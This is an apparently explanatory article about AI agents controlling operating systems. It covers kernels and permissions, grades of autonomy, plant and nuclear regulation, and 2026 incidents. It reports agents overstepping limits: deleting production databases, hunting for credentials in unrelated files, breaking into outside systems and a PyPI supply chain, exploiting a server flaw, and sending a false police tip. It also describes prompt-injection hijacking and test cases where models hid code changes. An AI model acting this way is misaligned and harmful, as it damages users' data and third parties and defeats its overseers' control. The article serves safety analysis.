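# Should AI systems control operating systems directly? Advice, action and supervised automation in high-stakes software

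## What it means for an AI to control an operating system

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, is the software that runs a computer's hardware and decides what each program may do. Nearly every computer in an office, hospital, bank or power station has one. For decades, its instructions came either from a person at the keyboard or from a program whose steps a person had written beforehand. Now they can also come from an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. People use agents to install programs, change settings and delete files on real machines. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools perform actions.

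People disagree about how much control an AI should have over an operating system. An agent with direct control can repair a fault at three in the morning, but it can also delete the wrong directory in under a second. An AI that only gives advice can do neither, because a person does the work and has the last chance to catch a mistake. Much of the disagreement concerns what a running agent can access, which depends on how operating systems grant authority.

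### The kernel, accounts and administrator rights

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. Ordinary programs have no direct access to the disk, the network card or each other's memory. The processor enforces this split by running the kernel in a privileged mode and everything else in a restricted mode, where the instructions that operate the hardware do not work.

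So to save a file, a word processor has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The program specifies the operation and its details (which file, what data), hands the processor over to the kernel, and waits. The kernel checks whether the program has permission, then either performs the operation or returns an error. Programs also use system calls to open files, start other programs and send data over a network. Linux has several hundred system calls.

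The outcome of the check depends mostly on the user account. Every program runs under an account, and the kernel compares that account with the permissions on the file or device the program is trying to use. Not all accounts belong to people. A web server or backup program usually has its own account, with access to little beyond its own files.

The root account on Linux bypasses most of these checks, and administrator rights on Windows are roughly equivalent. A program running as root can read or delete anyone's files, create accounts and switch off record-keeping. Unless the machine has special protections, the program can also load new code into the kernel. After that, no other program on the computer can reliably restrict it, because it has altered the software that enforces the limits.

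The kernel checks whether an account has permission to perform an action, but not the action's purpose. If the account has the right to delete a file, the deletion goes ahead, whether it is routine cleanup or destroys a year's records.

### One agent action, step by step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. For example, an engineer might ask an agent why a server has become slow. Each tool call is a single action the agent requests, such as running a command or editing a file.

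The host program, which is the software around the model, sends the model the engineer's question and a description of each available tool, including one that runs commands. A language model can only produce text, so it requests a command by writing a tool call in a fixed format that the host program recognises. The call might contain `df -h`, which lists how full each disk is. The host program extracts the command and runs it on the machine under some account. The command makes its system calls, the kernel allows or refuses each one, and the output comes back as text. The host program adds this output to the conversation and sends it to the model, which writes either another tool call or an answer for the engineer.

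Some agents work through the screen instead. They receive a picture of the desktop and return a position to click or keys to press, but the loop is the same. It can run for a long time. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a computer-use test from the research group XLANG Lab, one Claude model needed an average of 318 tool calls per task.

The kernel in this sequence deals with a program running under an account, not with the model. If the engineer starts the agent from their own session, then by default the agent can do whatever the engineer can do, and the kernel cannot tell the two apart. Surapani and colleagues point out that the party choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. An agent can then become what computer security has long called a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate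 authority for someone who has none. Agents are prone to this because the files and web pages they read enter the same stream of text as their instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this weakness by planting text in material the agent will read, in order to redirect what the agent does.

The kernel is also a more reliable place to put a limit than a model, because it applies the same rule every time. A developer can train a model never to touch a certain directory, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the model will then comply only with some probability. If a model refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1 percent. This is a good reason to enforce essential limits outside the model.

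Low-level rules can still fail to capture what an action does. For an agent that works by clicking, a rule about clicks is close to useless, because the same click can close a window on one screen and approve a payment on another. Someone still has to find a level at which rules can be enforced and can distinguish actions by their effects.

### Five grades of control

"Should the AI have control?" is too coarse a question, since control comes in degrees. Five grades cover most of the arrangements in use.

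| Grade | What the AI does | Who or what runs the command |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Describes the problem and the general remedies | A person, who also works out the command |
| Proposal | Writes the exact command | A person, under that person's own account |
| Approved action | Requests a command and waits | The host program, once a person agrees |
| Limited autonomy | Acts without asking, inside fixed limits | The host program, under a restricted account |
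| Full control | Acts without asking, on anything | The host program, with administrator or kernel rights |

Explanation and proposal together make up advisory mode, in which the AI recommends and only a person or a separate system can act. Proposal and approved action look nearly identical to the person approving them, but the software's permissions differ. With a proposal, the AI's software needs no permission to change the machine, so a faulty command has no effect until a person or separate system runs it. With approved action, the host program already has that permission, and the program itself pauses to ask for approval. If someone turns the pause off, or a bug skips it, the kernel will run the command like any other.

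The grades are adapted from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), which separates four jobs that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree. The paper draws these degrees from a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves, and one level higher it gives the person a limited time to veto. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the human.

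In these terms, the five grades mainly track the last two jobs. Moving from explanation to proposal hands the AI most of the work of choosing, and every later move hands over more of the carrying out. Gathering and analysis can vary separately. An AI could read every log file in a company around the clock, through an account that can read and not write, and remain in advisory mode. (Reading has risks of its own, since a log may contain passwords, and Surapani and colleagues count reads among the actions that need authorization.)

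The opposite combination, complete autonomy in action with no analysis, is also common. For decades administrators have scheduled small scripts that delete log files after thirty days. Hardly anyone objects, because a person chose the action in advance and can read the whole script in a minute. An agent at the higher grades both chooses the action on the spot and performs it.

### A full disk at a water utility

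Suppose a water utility's server stores readings from pumps and treatment tanks, and its disk is 96 percent full. If the disk fills up, programs on the server can no longer write to it, and new readings are lost. The AI suggests deleting old logs, which are records that programs keep of their own activity.

At the explanation grade, a technician describes the warning to the AI, which replies that logs often fill disks, explains how to find the largest directories, and advises checking their contents before deleting anything. The AI may have no connection to the server. It can still be wrong, but its errors can affect the server only through the technician, who looks at the actual machine before acting.

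When the AI makes a proposal, it writes the command `find /srv/readings/logs -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`, which deletes every log file in one directory that has been unchanged for more than thirty days. The technician may read it, perhaps remember that the utility has to keep some of those records for longer, and change the number, or may paste it in without reading it.

Approved action lets the agent inspect the system itself. It finds the directory and requests the deletion, which the technician approves through an on-screen prompt. The agent then checks the disk, which an adviser could not have done. Suppose the disk is still 96 percent full. This happens on Linux when a program still has the deleted file open, because deletion removes the file's name but the kernel keeps the data until the program closes the file. The usual remedy is to restart that program, so the agent sends a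 second approval prompt. If that program collects the pump readings, restarting it would interrupt them, even though the request looks like more routine cleanup.

Under limited autonomy, the agent runs from an account that can write only to a single directory of old logs and cannot restart anything. A sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, might confine it further. The agent can clear that directory overnight without waking anyone. If this doesn't free enough space, the kernel blocks anything else it tries, and a person has to take over.

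With full control, the agent can finish the job whatever it involves, but nothing on the server will stop it from acting on a bad guess, even a plausible one. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, used to keep the records it needs for recovering from a crash in a directory called `pg_xlog`. Administrators short of disk space mistook these for ordinary logs and deleted them, and some lost data permanently. In 2017 the developers renamed the directory to discourage the mistake. An agent with root rights could make a similar mistake and also delete the record of its own commands, whereas the server would refuse such deletions from the restricted account.

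### Ordinary IT and operational technology

The server in this example sits close to the boundary between information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT stores and moves information for uses such as email, billing and payroll. OT means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. At a water utility, OT includes the small controllers that switch the pumps on and off, and the screens on which operators watch them.

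Office computers and plant control systems call for different habits. If an agent damages a billing file, the utility can restore it from a backup, but it cannot recall water that has already left the plant with the wrong dose of chlorine. Restarting a machine is a reasonable first step in an office, but it may halt a physical process in a plant, where equipment often runs for months without a break.

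Ordinary IT servers can affect a plant in several ways, so an agent with a free hand on the IT side could do so even if it had no access to the OT side. Operators may rely on readings stored on a server to decide how much to pump or how much chemical to add. The plant and the office may share a login server. A server connected to both networks gives anything that controls it a route between them. Even without such a route, trouble on the office's computers can stop the plant. In May 2021 criminals used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, against the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the US East Coast. The company shut down its pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

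A machine's importance therefore depends on what relies on it, regardless of which department owns it. This is hard for an agent to judge, because the machine often holds no record of what relies on it. For example, a server's files may not show that an operator two buildings away is watching its numbers.

### How well agents operate computers in late 2026

*OSWORLD 2.0* tests, among other things, how agents handle hidden facts of this kind. The median task among its 108 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using a tutorial, an old web portal, a mailbox and a bank site, and a new email changes the situation halfway through. The benchmark scores agents by comparing the computer's final state with about 27 checkpoints per task.

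Agents now do well on this kind of work. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model, released in November 2026, scored 89.3 percent on version 2.1 of the test, compared with 81.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score in June was 54.8 percent, but that was on version 2.0, so the size of the rise is only approximate.

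These are partial scores, the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, which is much lower. In results collected by Steel.dev, the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9 percent and fully completed 41.7 percent of tasks. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so these scores are not directly comparable with other companies', but both come from the same run and the gap between them is large.

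For work on a server, the strict figure is more informative, because an agent that stops the database, clears the disk and then fails to restart the database has done two of its three steps correctly but left the utility without a working database. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar shortfall in everyday work. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

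Completion scores also leave out harm done along the way. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a separate safety test built from computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 percent, where lower is better, compared with 22.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but agents now carry out so many tasks that even a small rate would cause regular accidents.

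## How agents with direct access have caused damage

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic check on the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent may take a dangerous action. The agent may go beyond what the user asked for, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions an outsider planted in material it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. The best-known accidents of 2026 come from the first two, often both at once.

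### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it goes too far while trying to help, and keeps a log of such cases. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which software uses as passwords. This behaviour is hard to detect because it isn't hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving, even though the user never authorised it.

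With honest mistakes, the concern is what engineers call the blast radius, meaning everything an action can damage. A user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A rough way to separate mistakes from overreach is to ask whether the action would still be objectionable if the agent had its facts right. This user would have been content if the agent had picked the right job, but the search for tokens would be objectionable even if it had turned up the right one.

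Attackers can use prompt injection to take control of an agent. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a demonstration in which a researcher did this by asking the agent to summarise a web page. The attack relied on a series of small choices by the agent, such as trying a second download tool, following a redirect and unpacking an archive. Each choice would look defensible to someone reviewing it in isolation, but nobody had approved the whole sequence.

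Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not currently see models with goals of their own in practice. The evidence for such goals comes from constructed tests. Researchers on Anthropic's alignment science team describe models acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. Agents in these tests altered records and hid a change to a program's code.

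Some real incidents resemble this behaviour at first sight. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

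Anthropic first attributed this to confusion, because the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, but later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the network was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reading of evidence, and found no goal beyond the exercise. By that account, the PyPI incident is an extreme case of overreach. Anthropic is judging its own product, though it has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

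### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About thirty hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

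The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found login details that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had given it a credential for that, but it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deleting storage.

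A single request deleted the volume that held the production database, and the whole episode took nine seconds. The backups that Crane could see disappeared too, which left him with a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

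Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on April 30 that both companies said they had restored the data. Crane's first account, which many people still repeat, therefore overstates the permanent loss, though the incident did disrupt his customers.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's had the broadest scope, covering the entire account. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both had an interest in the answer, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend. Even by Railway's description, the ordinary tokens differ in which projects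 they can access, and none is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses. So Crane seems to be wrong that he had no alternative, but right that he could not have limited a token to the job he wanted done. A token restricted to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion.

They also agree that Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website but lacked this safeguard for programs, whose deletion requests took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to programs.

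PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, one of which forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model that has to explain an earlier action can write a plausible explanation from the transcript, whether or not it describes what caused the action, so Crane is too generous in treating this "confession" as evidence "on the record". Anthropic made a similar error when it relied on Mythos 5's statements about the simulation. The PocketOS transcript does show that the rules were in place and did not stop the command.

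If the guess is accurate, the PocketOS incident had two of the causes. The agent misjudged how much the deletion would affect, and it had already overreached by taking a token from an unrelated file to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

### A live database in a field for disposable ones

Three months later, a developer lost a database in an accident that involved much less overreach. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates it to July 28, 2026. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to read the project's code, run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

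It used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through migrations, files that each describe one change. To work out what a set of migrations would produce, Prisma can replay them in a scratch copy called a shadow database. According to Prisma, the tool erases this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, since the copy exists to be erased. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but hosting services often don't allow this, and in that case the user has to supply the address of one.

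The agent supplied the address of the live database. Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those that held users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 comparison set-ups. Prisma did not recreate two tables, which held blog posts and access keys, because the old migrations did not include them.

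Within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done, although Abdelwahab wrote that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies of the data.

Antipov blames the access as much as the model, because the agent could run dangerous commands on the live system with no isolation, no restricted role and no human confirmation. Confirmation might have been the weakest of these safeguards, because the command was `prisma migrate diff`, and "diff" usually means an operation that only compares two things. To catch the mistake, a developer glancing at the command would have had to notice that one address in a long line belonged to the wrong database.

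Similar reports involve other companies' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that they asked for help with an administrator login and then found an entire Supabase database empty. The user said the agent had been trying to reset a password, but that explanation came from the AI itself, so the cause is less certain than the data loss.

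### Files behind a directory link

The accident in which an agent deleted 48,000 files did not involve a database or a cloud provider. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported in late September that the agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. It finished most of its tasks. One task was to rebuild a testing environment, which involved clearing out the old one.

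The old environment contained junctions, which are Windows directory entries that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere on the machine. Deleting a junction removes only the pointer, but a program that treats the junction as an ordinary folder will first delete its contents, which are the real files in the other folder. The agent made this mistake and deleted about 48,000 live working files in under two minutes.

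SC Media UK gives no details of the agent's permissions, but they must have covered the live files as well as the test ones. If the agent's account had been able to write only to the testing environment, the system would have blocked it at the first live file.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files so that programmers can undo mistakes, and made the file history unrecoverable. Developers who discussed the case on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy. A version history protects against bad edits, but the agent had access to this one, so the project also needed a copy outside the agent's reach.

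### Forms and tokens on other people's websites

In all of these deletions, the agent damaged its own user's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers cases in which Claude models acted on websites belonging to others, including US government agencies.

The most widely reported case began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the disclosure, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia page about an unsolved homicide and sent a message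 through its tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

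Other cases involved more skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, used it to get the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5, working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the required fee.

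Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot otherwise complete a task. The agent at PocketOS did much the same when mismatched login details blocked it. The police tip doesn't fit the label well, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model was only producing example content. If so, its error was about what the form was connected to.

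Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Its rules for the test prohibited some actions but omitted an important one, and no person or program checked the form before it was sent. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

### How often agents cause damage

None of these accounts includes the number of similar sessions in which agents caused no damage. Without that number, a handful of accidents in a year could reflect a high accident rate or a very low one.

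The cases are also self-selected. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, but an owner who quietly restores a backup attracts no public attention. Some companies have good reason to keep an accident private, so the public record probably misses many cases and overrepresents dramatic ones.

Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Opus 5 accident, but two are articles about the third, the developer's Reddit post. One of the articles puts the accident in early August, though Antipov published his account on July 30. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, records the deletion of all backups and significant data loss, but it predates the news that PocketOS had its data back.

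Vendors have better data, but their counts can also be misread. To test its automatic check, Anthropic used 52 real overeager actions, from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, and a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The company collected the two sets separately, so dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give a meaningful accident rate.

Some figures can be expressed as rates, and these vary enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test as a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so the rate is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in office work.

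After the break-ins it assessed in September, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity. But the transcripts included training runs and many tests, and in most of them the model may have had no way to reach anyone else's computer. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and kept only 9.2 million transcripts. The search also would not have counted smaller accidents, such as a lost personal database.

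Rates from routine monitoring are probably closer to what an employer would want to know. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of getting around restrictions below 0.01 percent of completions. If a completion means one response from the model, the rate for a whole task could be much higher. One Claude model averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWORLD 2.0*. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a task of that length would have about a 3 percent chance of at least one such event, assuming one call per response and independence between responses. Monitoring rates also leave out any incidents that went undetected.

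The same summary shows how much the setting matters. In Claude Code tests where the evaluators wrote the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. This is good evidence that the newer model is safer under that kind of pressure, but it doesn't measure the chance of losing a database in ordinary use.

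Human administrators delete databases too. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear a directory on a secondary database server but ran the command on the primary one. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes, and GitLab permanently lost roughly six hours of changes to its database. The Opus 5 agent made almost the same mistake, so humans and AI agents can both confuse a live system with a spare one and do serious damage within seconds.

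A fair comparison would need accident rates for people and agents doing the same jobs with the same permissions. The incident reports cannot provide these, but they do suggest a difference in kind. GitLab's engineer used access that came with the job, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a credential and used it for something nobody had requested. People do this too, but an employer can usually assume that an administrator who hits a login error will ask a colleague before trying keys found in other people's files. Owners cannot safely assume this of current agents, so an agent may end up using more access than its owner meant to grant.

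Some protections, such as separate backups, work whether a person or an AI agent makes the mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left up to 615,000 members unable to see their balances. Nobody has attributed the deletion to an AI agent. UniSuper had kept backups outside Google Cloud.

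## Keeping AI to advice, outside the control path

In every database deletion described above, the agent had the access it needed, whether or not its owner knew. The most direct remedy is to remove that access. An AI in advisory mode stays outside the control path, the chain of software and equipment that carries a command to the thing it changes.

Industrial plants have the most developed version of this arrangement. They had reasons to keep outside software away from their controls long before language models existed.

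### How a plant keeps AI outside its controls

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, published it on December 3, 2025, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. (Separate guidance from May 2026 deals with AI agents in particular.)

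The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of sorting a plant's computers into layers by how close they are to the physical process.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
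| 2 | The screens and software that operators use to supervise a process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

The water utility's server of pump readings would probably be at level 3. AI is already used below that level, even in some of the controllers, so the agencies are not trying to keep all machine learning out of the plant. But a small model trained for one task is much easier to test across the readings it is likely to receive than a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

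An AI on the business network still needs data from the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing that data out from the plant network. A program inside the plant network starts each transfer and copies selected readings to a staging server, where the AI reads them. A firewall can then reject every connection that starts from the business side, so the AI has no standing route into the plant network. Giving the AI a login to fetch data directly would be more convenient, but anyone who took over the AI would have the login too.

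Even then, ordinary network connections carry some traffic in both directions, because the receiving computer has to confirm what has arrived. A plant that cannot accept this risk can install a data diode, which has a light source on the plant side and only a light detector on the business side. No software fault can send a command back through it, because it has no hardware for a return signal.

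This protection holds even if the model misbehaves. If an attacker hides instructions in a maintenance report and the AI follows them, it can give bad advice or leak the data it holds, but it cannot open a valve. Leaks are still serious, and the agencies warn that network diagrams and safety documents are highly valuable to attackers.

People bring the AI's recommendations back into the plant. The agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing change management process, which covers any change to its equipment or settings. Typically an engineer writes up the proposed change, a colleague assesses what else it could affect, a manager approves it, and the staff who carry it out have a plan for reversing it. An AI's suggestion enters at the first step and gets the same scrutiny as an engineer's.

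Keeping AI to advice suits slow decisions. The agencies work through an invented case in which an AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. If the prediction is wrong, the plant may replace a part too early. Staff have weeks to inspect the generator before they decide, so waiting for their review does very little harm. Waiting could do much more harm if the generator were overheating and someone had to act within a minute.

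The agencies are firmest about physical safety, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because the models may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible information. They are less strict about control in general, leaving room for exceptions. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Where an AI does update control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

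### The rule for reactor controls

US nuclear regulation looks stricter. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear rules bars a plant's owner from letting "anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator" manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions such as trainees working under supervision (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, June 2026). A licensed operator has to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

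The rule's definition of "controls" in the eCFR includes only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly how fast the chain reaction is growing or shrinking. For other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, the rule requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. It doesn't cover equipment that can affect neither, such as a billing server.

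The rule allows automatic systems to act, not just advise. Reactors have long had systems that adjust power or shut the reactor down without waiting for anyone, and the rule ensures that a qualified person is present and responsible while they run. An AI agent that moved the control rods on its own judgement would still be hard to reconcile with the rule, since only a person can hold an operator's licence.

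The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has begun to allow more automation in newer designs. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes Part 53, an optional set of rules that took effect on April 29, 2026. Part 53 keeps the ban on unlicensed people at the controls, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, but changes the rules for load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to match demand for electricity. The plant must have a way to refuse a demand that could endanger it, and an automatic protection system or an automated control system can now do this, not only an operator.

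Part 53 also creates a lighter form of operator licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) links this licence to plants that do not rely on people for their core safety functions. NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a draft rule for very small reactors, would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation. The commission is also revising its existing rules on operators' licences, as it announced in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

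In its newer rules, the NRC relaxes the human role mainly because of the reactor's design. If a small reactor cools itself after a fault and could release little radiation, a bad command from a person or a machine matters less. A server with the only copy of a company's records has no such physical protection, so the rules offer little support for giving an agent control of it merely because the agent has become more capable.

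### The case for keeping agents out of the operating system

Meredith Whittaker, president of the secure messaging service Signal, is at least as worried about what AI agents can read as about what they will do, which is the usual worry among people who object to agents in plants.

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. Those devices still have to display the messages as readable text. Phones protect this text by isolating apps from one another. A game, for example, cannot open a messaging app's files. This isolation is usually weaker on desktop computers, where many programs run under the same user's account. An agent that books a restaurant and tells the user's friends about it has to cross these boundaries because it needs access to the calendar, the browser, the messages and a means of payment.

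In Nolan (2025), *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, Whittaker said "That access is an attack vector" and that it nullifies Signal's reason for being. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can read the messages without breaking any encryption. CyberInsider reported that Whittaker, speaking at Davos, described the design as "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. An app's developer can do little about this, since the operating system controls what the app can keep private.

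Whittaker made the case again with Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president for strategy and global affairs, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025. One of their examples was Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of the screen and makes them searchable. Signal had responded to Recall that May by marking its window as copyright-protected, which makes it appear blank in screenshots. Signal said Microsoft had left it no better option, and warned that the setting could interfere with screen readers for blind users.

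There is some evidence that these risks are real. CyberInsider describes research by Jamieson O'Reilly, who found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent, exposed on the public internet. One contained the credentials for linking a new device to a Signal account, so anyone who found the page could have read the owner's private messages. The immediate cause was careless configuration, but the damage could be that serious only because one agent had access to so many services.

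Limiting an AI to advice does not resolve this objection. Signal's leaders object to Recall even though it never sends a message or deletes a file. An assistant that only makes suggestions would still expose the messages if it read every app, so it needs limits on reading as well as on acting. Whittaker wants developers to be able to declare their apps off limits to agents. This is a much narrower demand than keeping agents out of the operating system entirely, because it would protect Signal while still letting an agent tidy up a disk.

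*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the risk to people rises with the control they hand over. It describes five levels of control. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, then which functions to run and with what inputs, then whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Errors compound at the higher levels, because a wrong fact that would have produced one bad sentence at the lowest level can lead the model to use the wrong tool and then take further steps based on the result.

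The paper's evidence is a qualitative review of products, surveys and earlier research, organised by values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. It gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how fast risk rises. The paper finds that autonomy brings benefits as well as risks for some values, including helpfulness to the user.

Its conclusion is also narrower than the title may suggest. Mitchell and colleagues oppose systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control. An agent confined to one directory of old logs seems acceptable under that definition. But their table of levels omits the phrase about constraints, so by its wording almost any coding agent in use today is fully autonomous. The first definition is more useful, because the harm an agent can do by writing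 code depends largely on what that code can reach.

### What advisory mode gives up

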